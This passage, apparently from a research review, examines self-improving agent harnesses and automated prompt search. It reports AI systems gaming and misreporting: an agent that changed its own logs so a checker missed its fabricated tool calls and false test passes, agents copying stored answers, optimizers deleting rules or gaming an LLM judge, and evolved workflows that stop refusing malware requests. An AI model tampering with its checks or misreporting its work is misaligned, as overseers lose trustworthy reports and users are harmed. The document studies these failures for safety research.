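Some of $G$ may come from learning which answer format the evaluator accepts. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a human-written, 18-word instruction to reply with the shortest phrase that answers the question. This raised the model's score on SQuAD, a reading benchmark, by 66.2 points, but 96.1 percent of its earlier replies already contained the right answer, inside a longer sentence that the evaluator marked wrong. Such an instruction doesn't use extra computation or exploit quirks of particular questions, so a reviewer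 could reasonably leave its gain in $G$, although it would add nothing for a reader who is happy with a full sentence.

The hardest problem is that what counts as a shortcut depends on the intended task. For someone who only wants to complete ALFWorld games, a fast program that needs no language model is an excellent design. Ding and colleagues count it as overfitting because they take the task to be broader, such as following household instructions. The warning about long patches raises a similar problem. Engineers often advise keeping a bug fix small, but a limit of 12 added lines would discourage a correct repair that needs 50.

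The SpreadsheetBench skill from Yang and colleagues is another borderline case. Its evaluator reads the values in the cells, so the skill has the agent write computed values even when the request mentions formulas. This would leave someone who wanted a total that updates when the figures change worse off. When Yang and colleagues moved a spreadsheet skill from one coding agent, Codex, to another, Claude Code, the success rate rose from 22.1 percent without a skill to 81.8 percent. That is strong transfer between agents, but the benchmark and scoring method were the same.

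Such cases need new tasks that keep the intended goal but break the suspected pattern. On LiveMath, some questions could include the recurring sentence as a wrong option. An agent that pursued the score would stop choosing the sentence in those questions if it could tell it was wrong. The Meta-Harness agent would still choose it, because its code returns that option regardless of the question.

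## What happens to behavior the evaluator scored wrongly or not at all

The LiveMath shortcut worked because the questions gave the answer away, and the evaluator graded every reply accurately. In other searches, the evaluator gave high marks to bad work or never measured something that later mattered, such as whether a coding agent refuses to write malware. A search can select for a fault that the evaluator rewards, and it may leave an unmeasured fault in place because removing it doesn't raise the score.

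### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Zhang and colleagues encountered a faulty score when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to make a coding agent's reports more truthful. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its result, wrote them as ordinary text, and then reported that all the tests had passed when none had run. To stop this, the team let agents rewrite their own code for 150 rounds and scored each version on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, a version earned one point if a checking program found no false tool reports in its logs, and a second if it had earned the first and every model call used a tool.

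One version of the agent reached the maximum average score of 2.0 after two modifications without solving the problem. It had changed its own record-keeping so that the checking program no longer detected false reports, although its instructions ruled out such a change. Another version partly solved the problem without such an exploit and scored 1.67. A search that returned its top scorer would have returned the first version. The team had hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that this kind of exploitation happened more often when the agents could see it. This was one run on three tasks, so it shows that an exploit can outscore a real fix but not how common such exploits are.

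*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar failures from months of automated prompt revision in commercial use. In one group of tests, an agent decided whether a contract clause broke company policy, quoted the offending words and explained why. A language model then judged whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. One revision made the agent begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of terms the judge favored. The judge's approval rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

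These test sets had between 9 and 19 cases, and no single number of cases in that range could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably come from different numbers of cases. They are therefore better evidence of a large jump than of its exact size.

Two of Wahi's other cases left the prompt worse than before. In one, a software error had labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission and lost marks for it, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In the other, an optimizer revising a prompt for rating code quality replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The replies no longer contained any ratings, so the surrounding program filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. These default ratings happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original prompt's were, with an average error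 of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the placeholder prompt counted as the better one until a person noticed.

### Tampering in published runs

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such changes in the published records of five systems. They count an edit as harness tampering if it breaks an obligation such as recording results faithfully, staying within permitted files or including every required test. The label depends only on what the edit does, regardless of the agent's intent or whether the edit raised its score. A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audited the changes from each round. ScientistOne, an automated research system, is a borderline case because its agents edit their workspace instead of their own harness.

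| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Average findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | – |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The behaviors the audit found often persisted. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The audit could not trace lineages in ADAS because its published records don't include which agent descended from which.

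The rates for whole rounds may be too high. In a test with planted edits, Luna found 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If each clean round contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3 percent chance of being flagged, about 48 percent of clean rounds would have at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits in the test were written to resemble tampering. Luna also misses some real tampering, which lowers the measured rates.

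The finding rate for ADAS, 84.6 percent of rounds, is another reason for caution. It can't mean that the same share of agents falsified their scores, because the program that scores a candidate is outside the candidate's own code. The largest group of ADAS findings, 42 percent, concerned how agents were run.

The lineages also don't show that the scores favored tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per round, so three generations of typical edits would leave about 3.5 in the final agent even if tampering had no effect on selection. Testing whether tampering helped agents win would require comparing the winners' ancestors with the agents that left no descendants. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful or malicious behavior in their agents, which is compatible with the audit because it doesn't assess malice.

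### What remains once the scorer is gone

An agent that seeks a high score should change its behavior when the scoring changes, while one that has a habit the score once rewarded will carry on as before. Suppose a law firm adopts Wahi's winning prompt, and its lawyers read the explanations themselves and dislike the preamble. An agent that wanted their approval would drop the preamble once it learned this. But the prompt calls for a preamble every time, so an executor that follows the prompt will keep producing one.

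The other artifacts also have their behavior written into their text or code, so it doesn't depend on the agent knowing that a score ever existed. The prompt without its tax rules will give the executor less help with tax clauses, no matter who marks the work. The gutted rubric will still produce prose without ratings, but it will lose its advantage without a program to turn that prose into 3s. The altered record-keeping in the Darwin Gödel Machine will keep hiding false reports from any check that relies on the same records.

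Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues on theoretical grounds that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make an evaluator's mistakes more common, even if nothing in the system represents those mistakes. This explains how a search can produce the habit even if the strongest of the three claims about objectives, that the agent pursues the score, is false.

The proposer may be different. In describing the preamble, Wahi says that the optimizer observed which words the judge favored, but also that nothing in the revision history had pointed it toward them. The optimizer couldn't see the evaluation program, but it received a diagnosis of the failed cases from another model that had seen the judge's verdicts, so it could have inferred what the judge favored. Even if it did, the prompt it wrote contained only a habit.

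The best evidence of score-seeking comes from the executors. In early runs with access to files, Wahi's contract agents found stored results that contained the expected answers and copied them. One agent identified the expected answer in its written reasoning and continued, "We will output this exact string." The agents passed all 47 cases this way, while the same instructions scored 68.1 percent in an isolated environment without tools. Copying the answers instead of analyzing the contracts looks like score-seeking. But the copying depended on the model and the files it could access, and Wahi does not trace it to a prompt that the search had selected.

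The evidence on finished prompts and programs therefore favors habits as the explanation. Most of it comes from reading the winners, because neither Wahi nor Zhang and colleagues reran a winner with the scoring rule reversed.

### What the score left out

AFlow had the lowest tampering rate in the audit, and some of its final workflows for the programming benchmark HumanEval had no findings at all. But a workflow can leave its evaluator alone and still become less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran AFlow on HumanEval for 20 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the executor. They then gave the best workflow RedCode-Gen, a benchmark that asks for harmful programs. HumanEval had never scored refusals. The table includes a second experiment, in which a coding agent built up a memory of strategies. (Safety also fell when models retrained their own weights.)

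| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful harmful requests before | Successful harmful requests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (AFlow) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The winning workflow, which looks harmless, has the model write three solutions independently and then chooses among them in a final step. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favor a more detailed solution, which in this test was sometimes the more harmful one.

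Suppose each of the three attempts refuses 36.3 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the final step picks any program over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do, which has a probability of $0.363^3$, or 4.8 percent. The measured rate was 5.6 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so other changes to the workflow probably contributed too. Still, a final step that is useful for ordinary programming could account for much of the fall in refusals. A refusal always fails on HumanEval, so discarding refusals never lowers the score.

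This was one workflow from one search. Shao and colleagues tried to fix it by telling the final step to consider safety, but refusals rose only to 13.1 percent and harmful requests still succeeded 77.5 percent of the time.

In the memory experiment, SE-Agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, Qwen3-Coder-480B refused about half of the harmful requests, down from nearly all. Shao and colleagues compared this only with an empty memory, not with unrelated text of similar length, so the drop may be due less to the strategies themselves than to having a long passage about coding in the context. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat the memories only as reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

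Another experiment gave models a record of past actions and the ratings that followed. The researchers wrote 40 cases by hand in which a previously successful action was wrong for the new request. In one, Gemini-2.5-Pro followed its record and offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. Across models, an average of 71.8 percent of responses were unsafe with the records, and none were unsafe without them. Because the records were handwritten, the result shows what a misleading record can do but not how often an agent would acquire one. In a simulated customer-service run, an agent stayed safe until it gave an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then its safety fell suddenly and sharply.

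At least some of these models' unsafe behavior seems to have come from following precedent, because telling them to treat the memories as reference cut the unsafe rate to 51.4 percent, although the recorded ratings had not changed. The models also had access to the ratings, so they may also have been acting in ways that would earn good ones.

The tool experiment is weaker evidence of change because it has no baseline. In each of 25 cases, the agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Averaged over eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. In 34.5 percent of cases the tool was insecure, and in another 31.0 percent the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. Agents that wrote new code for the second task might have done as badly, so the experiment does not show that keeping tools made agents less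 safe.

### Tracing a failure to an update

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue that Shao and colleagues showed that safety fell but did not establish that evolution caused particular failures. Their benchmark pairs each self-updating agent with one that cannot update. Both work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, bank records and health information.

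Each of the 48 sequences begins with five ordinary tasks. The updating agent learns whether it completed them and may revise one part of its harness (its instructions, memory handling or tools). The researchers then switch updating off and give both agents five safety tests. A language model judges safety, but the agents never see its judgments. The feedback therefore measures completion but not safety, much as HumanEval does, although the experiment doesn't search through many candidates and keep the best.

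With three models, the updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their partners failed none. They also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2 percent compared with 35.7. One agent had rewritten a tool that concealed private details by default so that it concealed them only on request.

Das and colleagues revised each test up to five times, looking for a version that the updating agent failed and its partner passed, so the contrast of 316 to zero does not measure how often updates cause harm. They present the method as a way to find failures, like deliberate attempts to break a system, and say the results may not represent other runs.

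The counts for all the versions they tried are more informative. The updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32.2 percent, and their partners failed 833, or 24.3 percent. The 7.9-point difference may still be an overestimate, because the revisions steered the tests toward cases that would separate the two agents. The reported significance tests also treat each version as independent, although many are revisions of the same task.

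More than half of the updating agents' failures occurred on tests that the unchanged agents also failed. Both agents in a pair failed in 591 attempts, only the updating agent failed in 514, and only its unchanged partner failed in 242. Updating may have helped in those 242 cases, though random variation between runs could explain some of them and some of the 514.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs let them attribute a failure only to the updating process as a whole. To attribute it to a particular rule or tool, they would need to compare two agents that differ only in that rule or tool.

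### Score pressure, side effects and the model

Selection for high scores best explains the cases where the exploit itself raised the score, as with Wahi's preamble and the perfect-scoring version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It may also have contributed to AFlow's lost refusals, since its benchmark gave no credit for refusing. Shao and colleagues compared only the starting workflow and the winner, so testing this would require running RedCode-Gen on the rejected workflows too. If the rejected workflows refused as rarely as the winner, the cause would be the kind of workflow the proposer writes, and selection would have contributed little.

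The memory experiments and *SEABENCH* show that safety can fall without selection among competing candidates. A few lines about finishing the task may be enough, because the executor applies them to requests their author never considered. Das and colleagues found that failures after changes to instructions often involved a new rule, with words like "always" or "all future", that overrode an earlier safety instruction. The score contributes by not penalizing such rules, even when it doesn't favor them.

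The third explanation is that the faults were already in the model. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, studied teams of agents in which a model generates the roles and their order, with no selection by score. They argue that the agents fall back on general aims from their training instead of following their assigned roles, and so save effort or hand over incomplete work. On the data-analysis benchmark DataBench, a team running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 percent, compared with 15.2 for a single agent. Comments from a small model trained to spot errors raised the team's score to 35.6. With Claude 3 Haiku on HumanEval, the same kind of comments made no real difference (79.8 percent without them and 79.3 with them).

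These results show that generated workflows can fail even when they aren't optimized for a score. They only weakly support the account of the agents' aims, because they concern failed tasks rather than harmful ones, and the comments could have helped just by supplying missing information.

The model does matter for safety. Qwen2.5-72B already fulfilled 54.4 percent of the harmful requests before AFlow changed anything. In *SEABENCH*, Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8 percent of the final safety tests after updating, while GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30.0 percent. But a weakness in the model can't by itself explain why Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4 percent of requests without the new memory and 54.4 percent with it, since its weights were the same both times. Most likely, the model could always have complied, the added text made it more likely to comply, and the feedback on bug fixing gave no reason to remove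 the text.

### Putting safety into the score

If safety falls because nobody scores it, an obvious remedy is to score it. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, did this for two threats: users who ask for something harmful, and harmful instructions hidden in a web page, file or other material that the agent reads. Let $U$ measure whether the agent completes the user's task and $S$ whether it avoids the harm. The reward is

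$$
R=\begin{cases}
U & \text{for an ordinary task}\\
S & \text{for a harmful request}\\
\lambda_U U+\lambda_S S+\lambda_{US}\,US & \text{for a hidden instruction}
\end{cases}
$$

The weights $\lambda$ are fixed. The last term gives extra credit for finishing the user's task while ignoring the hidden instruction, so an agent can't earn full marks by stopping work. The search changes one part of the harness at a time. It keeps the edit if the average reward rises by a set amount and safety, ordinary performance and execution quality do not get worse.

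Mao and colleagues also trained the model for their headline results, but they ran a separate test with the weights frozen. The table compares the starting harness with one with an evolved collection of written skills. AgentHarm contains harmful requests, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn contain hidden instructions. Scores are out of 100.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B: start | With skills | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: start | With skills |
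|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harmful score | 56.5 | 16.8 | 35.0 | 15.2 |
| AgentHarm: benign tasks | 83.1 | 77.5 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 2.4 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks | 59.8 | 65.0 | 44.3 | 49.5 |
| AgentDyn: successful attacks | 6.9 | 4.4 | 19.6 | 5.8 |
| AgentDyn: ordinary tasks | 15.0 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 15.0 |

Every safety measure improved, and ordinary performance fell in two of the six comparisons. The search used simulated tasks generated by language models, and the gains carried over to these three separate benchmarks. But the benchmarks cover the same two threats as the reward, so the results don't show whether the agents would write secure tools or keep a user's medical details private.

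Mao and colleagues gave their proposer less freedom than the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had. Their search edits safety instructions and skills, while the tools, the environment and the program that checks the outcome stay fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's false-report experiment, the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence about its own behavior. This difference may help explain why Mao and colleagues' search improved safety while the Darwin Gödel Machine also found a way around its check, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

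The skills' effect also depended on the model that used them. Mao and colleagues applied the skills found with Qwen3.5-4B, without further changes, to other models. Another model with 4 billion parameters benefited most. One with 1.7 billion gained little, while one with 8 billion became safer but sometimes completed fewer tasks under attack.

*Enmo Safety* (2026) reports less encouraging results from evolved safety instructions. Its prompts told models not to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms, and the revisions meant to prevent unnecessary refusals became increasingly fitted to the benchmark. Even after a redesign, the evolved prompt increased harm on a model it had not been tuned on, and its overall rate of unsafe behavior was never lower than that of the cheapest component.

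Some of that apparent harm may have come from the evaluation. With a corrected judge and a clean held-out set, the evolved harness was no worse than no harness on either model, and it reduced unnecessary refusals by GPT-5.3-Codex. *Enmo Safety* still recommends testing evolved instructions separately on each model. For models that already refuse most harmful requests, it favors marking outside material as untrusted and adding nothing else to the prompt.

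## Whether a broader or continuing evaluation closes the gap

When Mao and colleagues added safety to their reward, agents became better at resisting the two threats it covered. If the evaluator also shapes how agents behave outside their scored tasks, broadening it might improve their behavior on new tasks too. Researchers have tried scoring candidates on more kinds of task, limiting how closely the search follows the scores, and continuing to score agents after they move to a new setting.

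### Scoring on more kinds of task

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at broader evaluation. The researchers used Automatic Prompt Engineer to find prompts for GPT-3.5 on one dataset, then tested them on another dataset for the same job, such as judging whether a review is positive. In three of six kinds of task, switching datasets lowered scores only slightly. In the other three, some prompts scored more than 8 points below prompts found on the second dataset.

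Their remedy uses questions from the new dataset for which nobody has supplied answers:

1. The search writes several prompts from the old, labeled examples.
2. GPT-3.5 answers each new question under every prompt, and the program keeps the questions on which enough answers agree.
3. The agreed answers become the answer key, and the search runs on old and new questions together.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for DROP, which uses word overlap.

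| Searched on | Tested on | Old questions only | New questions added | Search on the new dataset, with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Flipkart reviews | 78.4 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA (everyday knowledge) | OpenbookQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.2 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| DROP, numerical answers | DROP, text answers | 20.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

The remedy closed 84 percent of the gap on OpenbookQA, 31 percent on Flipkart and 18 percent on DROP. On DROP, only 3.7 percent of the answers in the key were right, and a simple hand-written prompt did better, scoring 37.1.

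On the other two datasets, the answer key contributed little. Adding the new questions without answers had already raised accuracy to 77.5 percent on OpenbookQA and 80.3 percent on Flipkart. Questions without answers can't be used to measure a candidate's accuracy, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the proposer reading them. This estimate is rough, because repeated searches varied by several points.

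Prompts sometimes did better on a task when the search used data from a different one. On SocialIQA, prompts found on OpenbookQA scored 79.9 percent, while prompts found on SocialIQA itself scored 75.6 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenbookQA's more varied questions produced more robust prompts.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* applies a broader evaluation to whole harnesses. Four models each start from a 49-line harness with a command-line tool and little else. In each of five rounds, the model attempts 12 fresh tasks from each of five benchmarks, which include command-line work, software repair and customer service for a bank. The model, still running in that harness, then reads the records and scores from all 60 attempts and rewrites the harness. The program accepts any version that runs and stays within a limit on added lines, even if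 it scores worse than the previous one.

On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks, the harness gained 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and an average of 5.0 points over three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Most of Sol's gain came from Terminal-Bench, where its score rose from 66.7 to 84.7 percent. Its scores on two of the five benchmarks fell slightly.

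The study then ran one of Sol's harnesses on five benchmarks that were not used in the search. Codex is OpenAI's harness for its models.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| DeepSWE | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| APEX-Agents | 49.6 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Claw-Eval | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
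| Average | 58.5 | 70.9 | 71.2 |

The average gain was 12.5 points (95 percent interval 8.6 to 16.3), but nine tenths of it came from BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a large collection of documents. The starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and on 65 tasks the output was so long that the run stopped with an error. The evolved harness truncates long outputs, and with it the model answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

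This is a useful general repair, but the study doesn't show that using several benchmarks produced it, because no comparison search used the same number of tasks from a single benchmark. All four models added the repair in the first round, and one benchmark with long outputs might have prompted it just as well.

Luna's loss is more informative about the evaluator, because Luna had the same search tasks, instructions and starting harness as Sol. Luna added code that deleted old messages from long conversations, sometimes including the user's request. Runs then took longer, which Luna mistook for pointless repetition, so it cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6 to 31 percent. The scores reflected these failures, but the program did not reject versions that scored worse, so the scores could affect the harness only through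 Luna's interpretation of them.

### Limiting how the search uses its scores

RRSI, the method of Xia and colleagues, keeps the usual score but restricts what the proposer may write and which high scorers may win. The number of separate edits in one candidate may not exceed a limit that falls over the $T$ rounds of the search. Before rounding, the limit in round $t$ is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\right)$$

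If the limit falls from five edits to one, a candidate can contain up to five edits at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. A candidate with fewer edits can fit fewer quirks of the latest results and makes it easier to tell which edit helped. The proposer also receives a record of every earlier candidate. When progress stalls, it has to use some of its budget on parts of the harness it has not yet tried changing.

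Four further rules apply to selection:

- **Leakage.** Before the program scores a candidate, a language model reads the edits and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark.
- **Noise.** Repeated runs of the starting harness give an estimate $\delta$ of random variation. A candidate may not score more than $\delta$ below the best score so far, so a series of small losses can't add up.
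- **Cost.** If a candidate gains more than $\delta$, its relative increase in tokens, $\Delta C$, must satisfy $\Delta C \le \beta_0+\beta_1\Delta S$, where $\Delta S$ is the gain and the $\beta$ values are fixed. Larger gains can justify more computation.
- **Pruning.** The program lists recently edited components that have brought no measured gain, and suggests that the proposer delete them.

Xia and colleagues removed these limits in groups to see what each group contributed. The search used legal tasks from Harvey LAB, and the "other benchmarks" are three sets of office and professional tasks.

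| Harness | Search tasks | New Harvey LAB tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Search without limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Limits on selection only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| All limits (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The four evolved harnesses rank in the opposite order on the other benchmarks from their order on the search tasks. The harness with the highest search score gained 0.6 points on the other benchmarks, and the one with the lowest gained 3.9. The four differed little on new tasks from Harvey LAB. The table gives one result per condition, so differences of about a point may be noise, but the 3.3-point difference between a search without limits and one with all of them is harder to dismiss as noise.

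RRSI's harness uses 55 percent more tokens than the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the extra computation. Extra computation can't explain RRSI's lead over the search without limits, which used even more tokens.

In other fields, RRSI gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified after a search on Terminal-Bench, and 4.3 points on Frontier-Eng, an engineering benchmark, after a search on another engineering benchmark. Simulators grade both engineering benchmarks, so the gain there could not have come from exploiting a language-model judge's biases. The *TransHarness* comparison was less favorable to RRSI, whose rules rejected every candidate.

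The evaluator explains much more of the result if the leakage check and the cost rule count as parts of it. But that explanation depends on rules engineers added because task scores alone were a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Limits on proposals also mattered, and they aren't a form of evaluation.

HarnessCompass, from Zhang and colleagues, relies more on instructions to the proposer. The instructions bar edits that name particular tasks, tests or code, and they require each piece of advice to include a condition that the agent can check on an unfamiliar task. They include a test question, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" Advice has to go into the prompt or memory, and new code has to do something concrete, such as running a test, because code that tries to guess when advice applies may give it on unrelated tasks.

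The method also prompts the executor to report where the harness hindered it, once before it learns whether it failed and once after, and discards reports that the run record doesn't support. In each round, the method produces two new versions of the harness, one with changes only to code and one with changes only to instructions. The program scores both, takes the better one, and merges in compatible edits from the other. It accepts the merged harness if the better version scored higher than the current harness, so the merged harness isn't scored until the next round.

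The full method gained far more than AHE on held-out SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not run the method without its restrictions on edits, so AHE is the nearest comparison, but it differs in other ways too. The held-out tasks also leave the question about unseen libraries open. The benchmark draws on only 12 projects, and Django supplies 231 of its 500 tasks. Since the 50 search tasks were a random sample, most of the held-out tasks probably come from projects already used in the search.

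### Regression tests that the search keeps using

*Self-Harness* limits selection with regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. It uses two task sets, one visible to the proposer and one hidden. An edit must raise the pass rate on at least one set without lowering the rate on the other. If several edits pass in the same round, the program merges them.

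The final harnesses improved on both the visible and hidden sets in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The average gain was 17.9 points on the visible sets and 16.6 on the hidden ones, or 93 percent as large. But every decision also used the hidden sets, so their scores are weak evidence of how the harnesses would do on new tasks. An edit that lowered the hidden score would have been rejected, so a decline was nearly impossible apart from bad merges.

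Luck can also get edits accepted. For an edit with no real effect, the chance that the score doesn't fall is slightly more than even on each set, so the edit would pass both between a quarter and a third of the time. Rerunning the finished harness would remove the luck of particular attempts, but the search would still have chosen the harness for its results on those tasks.

Repeatedly using a hidden set to decide which edits to keep makes it somewhat more like a search set. The proposer can't copy answers from tasks it never sees, but it receives summaries of earlier edits, and the hidden tasks partly determine which edits are kept. Over many such decisions, a search can accumulate a lot of information about the tasks used to score it, as in the earlier example of the program with 2,000 stored answers.

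Selection can explain a small gain more easily than a large one. GLM-5's rise from 41.1 to 77.8 percent on AppWorld's 90 hidden tasks is far too large to come mainly from selection. Its rise from 48.5 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench is one extra success in 66 attempts. A third set of tasks, unused until the end, would give a fair estimate of both gains. Each estimate would still cover only one benchmark, and in the *TransHarness* comparison this method barely gained on a different benchmark.

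### Feedback that continues in the new setting

An agent can also keep receiving scores on a new task. Wang and colleagues, who had found no average gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is a human player's number of actions divided by the agent's, then squared and capped at 1. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the credit.

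The agents played the 25 public games with up to 2,000 actions. They started with VISTA, a well-engineered visual harness, with its self-updating memory switched off. In the comparison condition, the agent kept refining its play under that fixed harness. In the others, it could revise parts of the harness at any point during a game. The scores below are averages over the games.

| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
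|---|---|---|
| Only its play | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and other harness code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

When Opus had full freedom to revise its harness, it scored higher than with the fixed harness on 19 games, lower on four and the same on two. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive frames and marking routes. On one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. Both conditions had the same limit on game actions, so extra moves don't explain the gain, though the limit didn't cover the computation used to write tools.

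Gains were smaller on five longer games from EdgeBench, which include running a theme park and exploring a dungeon. Each agent had 12 hours, and the harness could be revised after every three submissions or two hours. With Opus 4.8, the average best score was 54.7, up from 48.3 with a fixed harness. With GPT-5.4, it was 49.8, up from 45.9. More than half of each model's gain came from one game, which was different for each model.

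These results show fresh adaptation to each game rather than transfer between games. Each game was its own search set, because the harness that scored well on it had been revised using feedback from that game. Wang and colleagues did not carry that harness over to another game, where it may have been useless. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the ability to revise the harness worked across games, given feedback from each one, much as the hyperagents' meta agents were useful on a new job only once they had scores from it.

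The scores also come from mid-2026 models, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. The best model scored under 1 percent at the benchmark's launch in March. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent in official testing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September, with a standard harness that lets a model keep notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup.

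These official figures aren't directly comparable with the experiment on the public games. But on those same 25 games, VISTA has a perfect score with Claude Opus 5 while revising only its memory. The memory-only version scored 59.3 with Opus 4.8, so the newer model removed the need for the extra tools that had helped the older one so much.

Continuing feedback can also make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. In a second stage, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* gave Sol's harness two more rounds on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval. Each round mixed 40 new tasks with 20 old ones that the model had already solved. Performance on held-out Claw-Eval tasks involving images rose by 10.4 points. But on GAIA2, one of the original five benchmarks, the score fell from 47 to 38 because the last update added a rule that made one category of task impossible to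 complete. None of the old tasks in that round came from that category.

### Requirements nobody scored

Of these interventions, continuing feedback gives the evaluator the most influence, because the score can still be used to correct the agent on the new task. Broader scoring has a less certain effect. It can reveal more failures, but the proposer has to understand them and a rule has to reject bad repairs. The experiments with restraint show that two searches using the same task scores can produce harnesses that perform differently on other tasks.

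All three depend on what someone chose to score. The starting prompt in HarnessCompass, for example, includes an instruction to state briefly what a command does before deleting or overwriting important data. SWE-bench tests the repaired code, not whether the agent gave this warning. Suppose that, to save tokens, a proposer removed the instruction. Adding more benchmarks that check only the final result would not reveal the loss. A leakage check would have no reason to reject the edit, because it names no task. RRSI's cost rule would favor the shorter runs, and its pruning rule could even suggest the deletion, since the warning never raises a score. Continuing feedback would help only if the new setting penalized the missing warning.

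The GAIA2 loss came to light because tests for that category already existed and someone reran them. A requirement without a test can disappear without changing any score. *Self-Harness* calls for stronger acceptance rules than pass rates when more is at stake. The multi-task study cautions that an agent might remove safety restrictions written into its own harness, and recommends keeping safeguards outside the code the agent can edit and reviewing the evolved code before use. Such safeguards can protect the warning even if no test scores it, provided someone has recognized that it matters.
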